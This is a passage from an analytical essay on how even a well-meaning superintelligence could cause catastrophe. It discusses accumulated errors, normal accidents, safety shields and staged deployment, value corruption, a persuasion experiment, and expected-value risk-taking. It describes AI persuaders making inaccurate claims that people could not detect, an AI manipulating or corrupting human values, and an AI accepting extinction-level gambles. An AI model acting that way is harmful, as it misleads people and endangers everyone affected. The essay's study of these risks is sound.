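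Real copies wouldn't agree on everything, because they would see different records and some of their errors would be random. They would be most likely to share errors that came from their training or from a theory they all accepted. Computers with the same hardware can also share errors. Ord and colleagues mention a fault in Intel's Pentium chip that affected three to five million processors. The mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered it after a Pentium gave different results from his other computers, but if they had all been Pentiums, they would have given the same wrong answer.

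### Faults that appear late

Turchin and Denkenberger also consider how a friendly superintelligence might fail after running the world successfully for years. An atom could decay and flip a single bit in the description of the AI's goal. The AI could introduce a new bug each time it rewrote its code, and it would become harder to test as it grew more complex. Its first programmers might also have left a "sleeping" bug that had no effect until a very late stage.

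Some of these faults could make the AI stop, and everything it controlled might stop too, including power and water, medical implants and defences against other AIs. Robots might carry on without supervision and become dangerous. The harm would be much worse if people had long ago dismantled the older systems they could run themselves, believing that the AI would always be there, because they might not have time to rebuild them.

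Turchin and Denkenberger cite Alan Turing's proof about computer programs to support the idea that an AI might halt without warning. They say that nobody, including the AI itself, can predict whether it will halt. Turing proved only that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Programmers can still prove that particular programs will or won't halt.

Engineers know how to protect against some of the other faults. A computer can keep several copies of important data and compare them, so one flipped bit needn't matter. Turchin and Denkenberger hope that a superintelligence would recover from most bugs by switching to something like a "safe mode". They think late halting is unlikely and expect AI risk to peak much earlier, after the first self-improving AI appears but before AI gains global power.

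They also suggest that a less centralised AI, built more like the internet, would cope better with bugs. But its parts would be more likely to conflict with one another.

### Errors that accumulate

In each of these cases, someone could in principle point to the mistake that caused the disaster. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, an online essay, summarises a theory in which there may be no such mistake. According to this theory, which its supporters call Substrate Needs Convergence, small unintended effects build up until no AI could control them. The essay does not take a position on whether the theory is true. It treats a superintelligence as a population of parts and argues as follows:

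1. No system can fully sense, model and control its surroundings.
2. A machine that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that it can't foresee.
3. Some of its parts will therefore come to favour growth more than the AI intended.
4. Natural selection will favour these parts over parts that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Protecting the original goals from this pressure would take more control than any system can have.
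6. Parts that serve their own needs will gradually replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Machines will have a competitive advantage over living things.

The essay concludes that a superintelligence would eventually destroy all biological life as a side effect, whatever its original values. The AI would wrongly believe that it had its own parts under control. By the time it discovered otherwise, there might be too many growth-seeking parts to remove, and the parts meant to correct errors might have changed as well. The essay compares this to cancer. The immune system destroys most cells that turn cancerous, but a few escape and can kill the body.

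Readers of the essay agreed that the fifth step was the crux. The essay supports that step with the example of three bodies moving under one another's gravity, whose motion is chaotic in the same way as the weather.

But as with the helmsman and the waves, control doesn't always need a forecast. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable orbit shaped by the gravity of the Sun and the Earth. Its operators keep it there by measuring its position and firing its thrusters every few weeks.

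One reader made a more general version of this objection. He wrote that some error is nearly inevitable, but small errors don't have to compound. People already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and a superintelligence could spend some of its resources on backups and other protections and choose tasks well within its abilities. Because designing protections takes intelligence, he expected control to be easier for a superintelligence than for people.

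Supporters of the theory reply that a more intelligent system also has more parts, which can interact in many more ways. The telescope's operators know what to measure, but an AI might not know which of its parts to watch. It could check each copy of its code against the original, but it would also change by learning and by building new hardware, and it would have no original to compare those changes with.

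Both replies are reasonable, but the theory holds only if protection falls behind in every possible design, and the essay doesn't prove this. When a reader asked for the proof, a supporter answered that people would first have to spend time understanding the argument. Without a proof, the theory describes what might happen to a careless superintelligence over a long period, but doesn't show that a careful one would fail.

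### The case for ordinary safety engineering

Shah and colleagues give the main argument against premise 4. They think it is "relatively implausible" that a mistake alone would lead to severe harm, meaning harm serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. Nobody is trying to get around the safeguards when an AI makes an honest mistake, so testing and other ordinary safety practices should work about as well as they do for human mistakes. These practices have already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, though Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because so few harms count as severe. They add that any system built to withstand deliberate attacks should also withstand accidents.

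They propose four ways to reduce the risk further:

- **Make AI more capable.** Better systems should make fewer mistakes.
- **Keep AI out of extreme situations.** Few settings allow a handful of honest mistakes to cause severe harm, and governments could ban AI from those. The leaders of the United States and China have already affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.
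- **Use shields.** A separate system checks that each action is safe before the AI carries it out. An AI that cooled a data centre used a shield to stay within safe operating limits.
- **Deploy in stages.** Developers test the AI where little can go wrong, fix the problems they find and gradually raise the stakes, as companies have done with self-driving cars.

The paper doesn't claim that this would be enough for a superintelligence. Its plan covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves "novel risks from superintelligence" to future work. It also assumes that AI will improve without large sudden jumps, so that developers can discover problems as they go.

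Even people have only a short safety record, because for most of history nobody had the power to destroy civilisation by accident. If we count from 1945, we have gone 81 years without such an accident. By the 3/*n* rule for runs of successes, this shows with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 4%. The flaw in the argument for RHIC applies here too, because we wouldn't be here to count the years if an accident had killed us.

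That problem is much smaller for disasters that would leave many survivors. No accident has ever killed a tenth of the world's population, and if one had, most people would have survived to remember it. This is evidence for Shah and colleagues' view, but it comes from humans acting with human power and at human speed. They also accept that dangerous new technologies are one of the areas where the argument is weakest.

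The mitigations are also weaker there. A ban on using AI in extreme situations works for nuclear weapons because everyone knows they are dangerous, but the danger of an experiment may be unknown until someone has run it. A shield for a data centre can check the temperature against a known limit, but one for mirror bacteria would have to account for nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. If it relied on the same false assumption as the AI, it would allow the experiment.

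### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that safety engineering could prevent every serious accident, even in industries that people understand. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system can affect one another in ways nobody expects, and tight coupling means that one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to step in.

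At Three Mile Island, operators didn't notice that important valves were closed, partly because a repair tag was hanging over an indicator light, a hazard that would have been hard to foresee. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the case to show how small interactions can have serious results.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Perrow's ideas to AI and points out that many accidents happen when everything is working as intended. Testing each part separately won't find this kind of problem, because showing that every component meets its specification doesn't show how the whole system will behave in use.

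In a normal accident, unlike an ordinary breakdown, the operators can't understand the events that lead to it, according to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021). Perrow's theory may therefore not fully apply to a superintelligence that runs much of the world. A superintelligence might have understood Three Mile Island immediately and opened the valves. It would be more vulnerable in systems of its own design if it made them as complex as it could manage. It would also face a trade-off that Perrow described in organisations. Decentralising a system loosens the coupling but adds complexity, and centralising it does the reverse.

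Perrow also thought many famous disasters were avoidable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that he did not count Bhopal, Challenger or Chernobyl as normal accidents, because he blamed serious failures by management. Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, responded to Perrow by studying organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as American air traffic control. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) argues that people and AI systems working together in high-risk settings will need to meet the same standard. Among other habits, it recommends continually checking whether the known inputs explain a system's behaviour or whether something else is affecting it.

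These studies support Shah and colleagues' claim that good practice can prevent most severe accidents, but it only works if people follow it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that AI developers often keep the "move fast and break things" attitude of consumer software, where a failure is usually just an inconvenience. A friendly superintelligence might be more careful than its makers, but at first it would depend on their work.

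Even if Perrow was right that accidents are inevitable, catastrophes may still be avoidable. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* draws on his work to argue that organisations should concentrate on stopping accidents from growing into catastrophes. That is possible when there is time to act between the first failure and the worst of the harm. For example, operators can shut down a power station's reactor, but they have no equivalent way to stop an organism that has already spread through the soil.

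### When the first failure is fatal

Staged deployment is the most promising of the four mitigations against unknown dangers, because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance what will go wrong. But it works only if early failures are small enough to survive and early stages resemble later ones. Self-driving cars meet both conditions fairly well. A low-speed crash harms few people and can reveal a fault that would also matter at high speed.

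The childhood vaccine would fail the second condition. A trial with a thousand children would limit the harm, but it would reveal nothing about fertility unless someone waited fifteen years for the results. The mirror bacterium would fail the first condition. Because it can copy itself, a single escaped cell could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so making the trial smaller wouldn't help much.

Shah and colleagues make the related point that severe risks in general need a very different approach from most other risks, because people can't wait to see them happen before deciding what to do. This is in tension with their confidence in ordinary safety engineering, much of which engineers learned from accidents. Aviation, for example, became safe partly because investigators could study the wreckage of one aircraft and change the design of the next.

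Castle Bravo shows how a successful test can miss a danger. The United States had successfully tested a large hydrogen bomb in 1952, but that bomb used liquid deuterium as its fuel and contained no lithium-7. The test therefore could not reveal the designers' mistake about lithium-7, which they discovered when Castle Bravo exploded.

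## Mistakes about what people value

The mistake about lithium-7 was obvious once the bomb exploded. Other mistakes may never be discovered, because the agent predicts every event correctly and is wrong only about whether the result is good.

Suppose people ask a friendly superintelligence to ease the pain of bereavement, and it develops a pill that ends grief within a day. It correctly predicts that the pill will be safe, that nearly everyone will take it and that nobody will regret it. Forty years later, people hardly mind when their friends die, and they put much less effort into the friendships they still have. They report record levels of contentment in surveys. If this is a catastrophe, nobody will point it out, because everyone who might have objected has taken the pill.

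An agent can also overlook a harm because it doesn't recognise that the victims matter. If a superintelligence tested its plans by simulating people in enough detail, the simulated people might be conscious and able to suffer, and it might delete billions of them in an afternoon. Writers on AI safety call this "mindcrime". The AI would know what it was computing but would think that the simulated people didn't matter. Christiano accepts that an aligned AI could make moral errors, including some that a philosophically sophisticated human would avoid.

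### How help could corrupt values

Wei Dai argues that an aligned AI could unintentionally damage human values. He notes that a machine learning program that labels ordinary photographs correctly may fail on pictures unlike the ones it trained on. Someone who searches for its weak points can also find adversarial examples, which are inputs, often only slightly altered, that make it confidently wrong. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. He thinks people probably behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define range of situations and often behave badly outside it.

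An AI could take people outside that range by giving them too much power too quickly. A village council that has spent years sharing out grazing rights might suddenly have to decide how many new people to create and what those people should enjoy. The councillors would answer, but their answers might be close to random because their moral development hadn't kept up with their power.

The AI might also offer people things that some part of them can't resist, like much stronger versions of today's addictive games and social media. It could do this even while sincerely trying to learn what they like, because trying thousands of options on someone and keeping the one they like best amounts to searching for adversarial examples. The optimizer's curse is similar, in that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose value was overestimated.

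Dai also worries that people might ask the AI for help with a moral question and that it might give them an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

He grants that new technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but he expects AI to make them worse by speeding up technology more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle it.

Another researcher replied that people can reason explicitly and notice when something is off, and that this ability has worked well in settings nothing like those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other. But he said that both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already want to believe, or one can be so confident that it overrides the other. He suggested Nazism and cults as cases where people had exploited this weakness in others, and he doubted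 that the check would hold against something much better at finding such weaknesses.

It isn't clear whether moral reflection or intuition is the safeguard. Dai counted moral reflection among humanity's built-in safety mechanisms. One of his readers felt that intuition was the safeguard, because a grand theory can lead someone to conclude that they should kill a whole class of people, even when they feel that this is wrong.

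Dai gave two reasons why a superintelligence might fail to avoid all this, even though it would presumably know about it and try. First, under some methods of alignment, the AI would care about the problem only as much as its users do, which may not be much. Second, even an AI that cared a lot might have no safe way to ask for guidance, because describing a radically new possibility to someone may change what they value. It may corrupt people's values despite trying hard not to if it isn't cautious enough, but if it is too cautious to ask, it may be paralysed or settle for much worse choices.

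### Christiano's request for a positive case

Christiano disagreed with Dai about the size of the risk, but he didn't dispute that people behave badly in some situations, or that thinking well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. Dai thought the danger from well-motivated AI corrupting human values was comparable to that from badly motivated AI. He put each risk above 20% if superhuman AI arrives within 20 subjective years, but said he wasn't sure how to argue for this.

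Christiano answered that if the risk was so large, there should be some positive argument for thinking so. He could give one for misaligned AI. With present understanding, people might well build an AI that isn't trying to do what they want. If it were competent enough, its intentions would shape the future, and people might build it before they understood the problem any better. He then sketched what a similar case for value corruption might look like:

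1. What people value may depend heavily on their surroundings.
2. The change within a single generation might be enough to destroy half the value of the future.
3. There is perhaps a 50% chance that AI will speed up this kind of change far more than it speeds up understanding of how to prevent it.
4. A better understanding could do a lot to prevent the change.
5. People have a realistic prospect of reaching that understanding in time.

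If steps 1 and 2 are right, the figures give an expected loss of about 25% from one generation's worth of change. Steps 4 and 5 don't affect this number, because they are about whether research would help. Christiano offered the figures only as plausible guesses and noted that the story depends on several uncertain things all being true.

Christiano had two main doubts. First, he thought that people in charge who care about the problem already have a fair idea of how to avoid it, by separating the development of values from the events that might distort it. In the extreme case, a person sits in a sealed room, thinks at their own pace and takes control of their resources only when they are ready. Someone in that room would never have taken the grief pill and could judge what it had done. Dai had pointed out flaws in such schemes, but Christiano thought they were unlikely to matter enough to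 change his priorities.

Christiano thought that knowing how to protect people's values wouldn't help much, because most people don't care how their values change. Dai didn't see why that would make the loss from lacking this knowledge small. He argued that if people don't care, AI designers have more influence over what people come to value, so it matters more that designers know how to use that influence well.

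Christiano also explained that when he ranked this problem well below alignment, he was comparing the returns to research, not the value at risk. His reply is therefore consistent with a large risk that research can do little about. A commenter on the online essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition* estimated that people will lose "easily >50%" of potential value by failing to think things through correctly. The commenter had in mind people who never escape bad ideas, or who ask their AIs to lock those ideas in. Like Dai's 20%, this estimate is a personal judgement without a calculation behind it, so it gives the strong conclusion little support.

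### An experiment on persuasion

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI can be, using four experiments that covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

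The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. All but the randomly chosen members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters also chose the issues and were paid to research them. The AI systems still shifted opinion more than any human group did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
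| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back after eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points, but its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to writing about as briefly and slowly as a debater. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them.

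Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, which is the result closest to Dai's fear. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave about 21p more than the control group, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7p more. So the AI could change what people did as well as what they said, at least when little was at stake.

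The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers again questioned 2,782 people from the opinion experiments. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A separate follow-up found no remaining effect on donations. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may talk to AI many times, and say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

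This falls well short of showing that AI can corrupt human values. The systems were told to persuade, whereas Dai's AI is trying to help. People can change their minds about a policy without changing what they care about, and some participants may have had good reasons for changing theirs. The AI's advantage also seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. There is no evidence in the results that it found arguments that fool people the way adversarial examples fool image classifiers. A superintelligence might find such arguments, but the experiments tested only models available by early 2026.

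### What ants could ask of humans

Even if nobody's values are corrupted, people may lack the concepts to say what they want from a superintelligence. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer points out that no human can give an example of an option that no human could think of. He therefore imagines that ants have aligned humans with their interests, and writes seven short memoirs in the humans' voices. He assumes that each method of alignment works as planned. The humans count as aligned if they do what the ants would want, as the ants' own concepts define it.

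In one memoir, the humans greatly enjoy killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the animals beside ant colonies and spear them, sometimes after an anteater has eaten many ants. The ants would have been better off without humans, but they couldn't have foreseen the farms and still can't understand them. On Carlsmith's definition, the humans have a misaligned goal, because the ants gave them the wrong thing to pursue. The story also shows that a harm can be invisible to its victims.

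The ants might prevent this by letting humans take only actions that ants can recognise, such as steering an ant in another direction. In the memoir about this rule, a fungus infects the ants, and the humans identify it and lead infected ants away from the others. The humans could cure the disease with an antifungal, but they aren't allowed to use one because no ant could understand what it was, and many colonies collapse.

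In another memoir, the humans have more freedom, but the Ant Hill is sacred and they may not alter it. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to protect the ants from new diseases, meteorites and the ageing of the sun. The ants are safe, but they can never leave Earth, though Conitzer suggests they might have liked to, because living elsewhere would require a slightly different kind of ant hill.

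Finally, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences rules, with some controversy, that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. The humans can't check this with the ants. Conitzer doubts the question has an answer, because ants that could understand the choice would no longer be the same creatures. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

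Conitzer concludes that no kind of alignment seems completely satisfactory for an AI as far above people as people are above ants. Such an AI's options might fit human concepts so badly that those concepts couldn't guide its choices. He doesn't think alignment researchers are wasting their time, because he suspects many of them have a more modest AI in mind.

A superintelligence might be only slightly smarter than a talented person, so people could still weigh in on its decisions with enough time and help. Conitzer finds it hard to be confident of this, because some things may be beyond human understanding, and people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. He thinks a more realistic worry is an AI that is vastly better than people at some things, such as engineering, but still worse at others. Such an AI might release a deadly organism by accident, so the mirror-bacterium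 disaster could happen even if the gap between AI and people is smaller than the gap between people and ants.

Researchers may also be thinking of an AI that imitates people very well without understanding much, or of one that isn't superintelligent but could build an AI that is. Or they may be imagining an AI that excels at everything but doesn't know what it is like to be human. It might know every chemical change that grief causes in the brain and still not understand why anyone would refuse a pill to relieve it.

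### Waiting until values are clearer

Shah suggested that a cautious AI could try to avoid the problem by putting off irreversible, high-impact actions until people understood their values better. Dai objected that whether an action is "high-impact" or "irreversible" already depends on what matters. Nobody can undo every physical effect of an action, so calling an action reversible means that people could restore whatever was valuable about the way things were.

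Suppose an AI fells an ancient forest and replants it, and two centuries later the new forest provides as much timber as the old one. The AI has reversed the damage if only the timber mattered, but it can never do so if that particular forest mattered. The AI might well class the grief pill as reversible too, because people could stop taking it whenever they liked. But people who no longer mind losing their friends would have little reason to stop.

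Some researchers hope to measure an action's impact without first knowing what people value. Shah proposed letting the AI do new things gradually and having people think for a long time before approving anything that seemed especially important. This would catch many mistakes, but only in actions that look important. It could miss a simulation full of suffering people, which might look like any other large computation. Dai also thought it unsafe to assume that people can answer whatever the AI asks. He compared a human to a badly designed AI that is full of security holes and has passed tests only on a narrow range of inputs. The AI would have to break its question into smaller ones that a person could handle safely, and it might do this badly.

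*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, an online essay, argues that people can't leave such questions until after they have built an aligned superintelligence. It holds that such an AI would either have its values locked in or be corrigible, meaning it would obey its masters and let them change its goals. If its values were locked in, its builders would already have settled the questions. A corrigible AI would leave them open, but the answers would depend on its masters, whose values Dai fears it might accidentally corrupt.

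### If there are moral facts

Whether the grief pill was a mistake depends partly on what makes an outcome good. If an outcome is good when people want it at the time, the AI made no mistake, because people wanted the pill and still do. If it is good when people would want it after careful reflection, the answer may depend on whether they reflect before or after taking the pill. Moral realists believe that some moral facts don't depend on anyone's preferences. If they are right, the pill could be a terrible mistake even if everyone would approve of it on reflection, both before and after taking it.

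Dai thought Christiano had overlooked this by describing the problem as one of how society's values evolve and how people would prefer them to evolve. Mathematicians, he said, want true beliefs, and wouldn't describe their work as having preferences about how their beliefs evolve. If morality is similar, someone could say exactly how they want their values to develop and still be wrong.

Whether there are moral facts could affect what an AI should do. Suppose a man asks it to help him discover his true values by shutting him away for ten years with a single book. Dai argued that if there are no moral facts, the AI can only check that he really wants this. If there are, it could also consider whether ten years with one book is likely to lead anyone to the truth, and warn him if it isn't.

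Christiano didn't think the difference would matter much in practice. Even if there are no moral facts, people can be wrong about their own preferences, because what they really want may depend on things they don't know. Either way, a good AI would warn the man if he would regret his plan once he understood it better. Christiano added that moral facts might make the problem easier, since people could correct their errors against something fixed.

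One of Dai's readers asked how a person's values could be wrong if there is no external standard for them. Dai replied that values probably make sense only in a small range of situations and produce random results outside it, and that it doesn't seem right to treat the random results as what someone really values. An AI that acted on those results would be making a mistake even if there were no moral facts, but it would be hard to say where the range ends.

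Conitzer thinks moral realism might make people more comfortable trusting a superintelligence, because the superintelligence would be more likely than they are to discover what is right. But he asks whether people would accept it if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually go extinct and filling the universe with a society of lizards. In that case, a superintelligence that did this would cause a catastrophe without making a moral mistake.

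Serving human values faithfully might not be safe either. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad draw on arguments that natural selection has shaped at least some human values in ways that give us reason to distrust them. They argue that, on a wide range of views about ethics, anyone trying to solve the alignment problem has to deal with these arguments. If people care more about their own group than about strangers only because that preference helped their ancestors have children, an AI that learned it perfectly might be copying an error.

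Questions like these lead Conitzer to suggest that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. He adapts the term from computer science, where researchers know of no fast method that always solves NP-complete problems. They still find good enough solutions to many of them, and he hopes that people might do the same for alignment. But a company looking for the shortest delivery route, which is a similar problem, can at least measure two routes to see which is shorter, while there is no agreed way to measure whether the world with the grief pill is better than the one without it.

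## How much risk a well-meaning agent would accept

An agent that knew exactly what people value could still take risks with it. A skier doesn't want to hit a tree, but she accepts a small chance of it on every run, and most people think the pleasure is worth the danger. A friendly superintelligence might reason the same way. Suppose it could wipe out malaria by releasing an altered mosquito, with a one in a million chance that the alteration would spread to other insects and destroy the world's harvests. Many people would tell it to go ahead. If the harvests then failed, the agent would have caused a famine through bad luck, despite its good motives.

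The first claim in Premise 5 is that good aims wouldn't rule out every action of this kind. How much that matters depends on how large a risk the agent would take, and how often.

### Expected value

A standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected value. The agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Let the future that people can already expect be worth 1, and extinction be worth 0. Suppose an action has a chance *p* of causing extinction and otherwise makes the future better by a proportion *g*. Its expected value is (1 − *p*) × (1 + *g*), which is greater than 1 when

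*p* < *g* ÷ (1 + *g*).

An agent that followed the rule would accept up to a 0.99% chance of human extinction to make the future 1% better. It would also have to estimate the improvement, *g*, and the chance of extinction, *p*. The optimizer's curse would tend to make its estimate of *g* too high, and a flaw in its safety argument could make its estimate of *p* far too low.

The acceptable risk shrinks if value has an upper limit. Suppose extinction scores 0, the best possible future scores 100, and the expected future scores 90. The agent would then refuse any risk of extinction above 10%, even for a chance at the best future. If the expected future scored 99, it would refuse any risk above 1%. But the agent may still accept a large risk when the expected future is far below the best one. At a score of 5, it would accept a risk of almost 95% for a chance at the best future.

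Without a limit on how good the future can be, repeated gambles become very dangerous. Imagine a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling the value of the future and a 40% chance of extinction. Its expected value is 1.2 times the current value, so the agent takes it, and the same reasoning applies the next time. Ten such gambles raise the expected value to 1.2^10, or about 6.2 times the original, but humanity's chance of surviving all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. All the expected value comes from the one case in 165 where people survive and have a future 1,024 times as good. If no future could be more than four times as good as the present one, the agent would stop after two wins.

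Nobody is likely to offer a superintelligence that gamble, but a long series of modest ones can have a similar result. Suppose each of a hundred projects makes the future 1% better and carries a 0.9% risk of extinction, just inside the rule's cutoff. Together they would make the future 2.7 times as good if humanity survived them all, but the chance of extinction would be 60%. An agent that maximises expected value would accept the whole series even if it considered it in advance, because the series is worth about 1.1 times the future it puts at risk.

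### Risks that add up

An agent that takes a one-in-a-million risk of disaster a million times will probably cause a disaster, whereas a 1% risk that halves in every period adds up to less than 2%, however many periods pass.

If the risks in successive periods are *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, the chance of surviving them all is

(1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × (1 − *r*₃) × …

If the risk in every period is below 100%, the chance of avoiding disaster forever stays above zero only if the risks have a finite sum. A constant risk, however small, makes disaster certain eventually. A falling risk can do the same. If the risk is 1% in the first century, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and disaster will eventually happen, although the total chance of it after a million centuries is still only about 13%. Long-run safety therefore requires the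 risk per period to fall fast enough for the sum to be finite, but people who care about the next thousand years can accept a weaker condition.

The accumulation of small risks is also a problem for the precautionary principle, under which decision-makers should avoid policies that are likely enough to do very serious harm. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises the problem in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). In a reply to her, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne explain that each development in AI may raise the chance of harm only slightly. An agent that applied the principle to one action at a time might therefore approve every step towards a disaster.

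Tiny probabilities cause a different problem when the possible benefit is enormous. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to create a vast number of happy lives in return. You hardly believe him, but if he names a large enough number, expected value favours handing over the wallet. A superintelligence might find a one in a trillion chance that some experiment would make the future 10^15 times as good. In expected value, that chance is worth a thousand times as much as the future people expect, so the agent would run the experiment even if it would almost certainly kill everyone. An upper limit on value blocks this reasoning, because no outcome can then be good enough to make up for such a small probability.

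### Caution for the sake of the long future

The same arithmetic can favour caution. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction shortens its expected future by ten million years, whereas waiting a century to make a project safer shortens it by a hundred. Bostrom proposed a rule along these lines, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is one that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential.

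Malaria doesn't threaten humanity's survival, so a superintelligence that followed maxipok would keep the altered mosquito in the laboratory and look for a safer cure. But the rule still allows some dangerous actions, because it covers risks from all sources. Suppose war and engineered diseases carry a 10% risk of extinction each century. The superintelligence could build a monitoring system that cuts this to 1%, but switching it on carries a one-time 2% risk of catastrophe. Under maxipok, the superintelligence would switch it on, because the system would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next century from 90% to 97%, and of surviving ten centuries from 35% to 89%.

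So even this very cautious rule supports the first half of premise 5. It also gives reason for optimism, because a friendly superintelligence could sometimes cause accidents and still remove more risk than it added.

The agent has more to lose the longer humanity would otherwise survive. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected future is then worth (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* centuries. At a risk of 20% per century, that is four centuries, but at 0.1% it is 999. Thorstad uses the model to argue that people who think the present risk is very high should often value efforts to reduce it less than they do, because humanity would probably die out from some later danger anyway.

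The model implies, uncomfortably, that a friendly superintelligence would have less reason to worry about its own mistakes if it were pessimistic about other risks to humanity. An action with a 1% chance of causing extinction shortens humanity's expected future by 1%. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, that is four years, and a cure for a common disease might well be worth more. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the same action shortens the expected future by ten centuries.

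Most pessimists avoid this conclusion by arguing that humanity is in a "time of perils", when risk is high but will soon fall to a very low level. Thorstad finds that this can make reducing risk extremely valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. He compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the time left.

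Thorstad doubts that the time of perils will end soon. One argument for a quick end uses Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model, in which people spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Under some conditions, the risk of extinction first rises and then falls quickly towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists blame new technology. He adds that countries tend to leave the cost of global safety to one another, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth, and some leading pessimists think this is a greater danger than a natural impact.

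A friendly superintelligence might overcome the second of these problems by coordinating safety work across countries. *High risk, low reward* leaves open whether AI could end the time of perils, but if AI did, its own mistakes would be part of the remaining risk. Suppose it removed every other danger but still had a 1% chance per century of destroying humanity by accident. On the simple model, the expected future would be 99 centuries. That is much better than four centuries, but only about a tenth of the expected future with an AI that had a 0.1% chance.

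### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), when a society should keep using an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. He has in mind an AI with the wrong values, but the same arithmetic applies to one that might do so by mistake.

In Jones's first model, each year of using the AI raises consumption by *g* and carries a risk *δ* of extinction. The society should keep using it while *g* ÷ *δ* is greater than the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts this value at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. If people valued every extra dollar equally, the value would be 1, and they would accept a 1% risk for 1% growth, much as the expected-value rule recommends. At 6, they would accept a risk of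 only about 0.17% for the same growth.

Jones then supposes that the AI brings 10% growth at a risk of 1% a year, a figure he says he made up. The society should keep using the AI until it is so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Value of extra consumption | Years of using the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
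|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly, with no upper limit on wellbeing (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Falls faster, with an upper limit | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| Falls faster still, with an upper limit | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the society shouldn't use the AI at all in any of the three cases. A friendly superintelligence that followed this model could therefore go from accepting a one in three chance of extinction to accepting none because its estimate of the risk changed slightly.

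In a second model, the society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. The table's second row sets an upper limit on how well off a person can be at any moment. With that limit, even an AI that delivered infinite consumption would justify a risk of only about 7%. If the AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would rise to about 30%, because the limit doesn't stop extra years of life from adding value.

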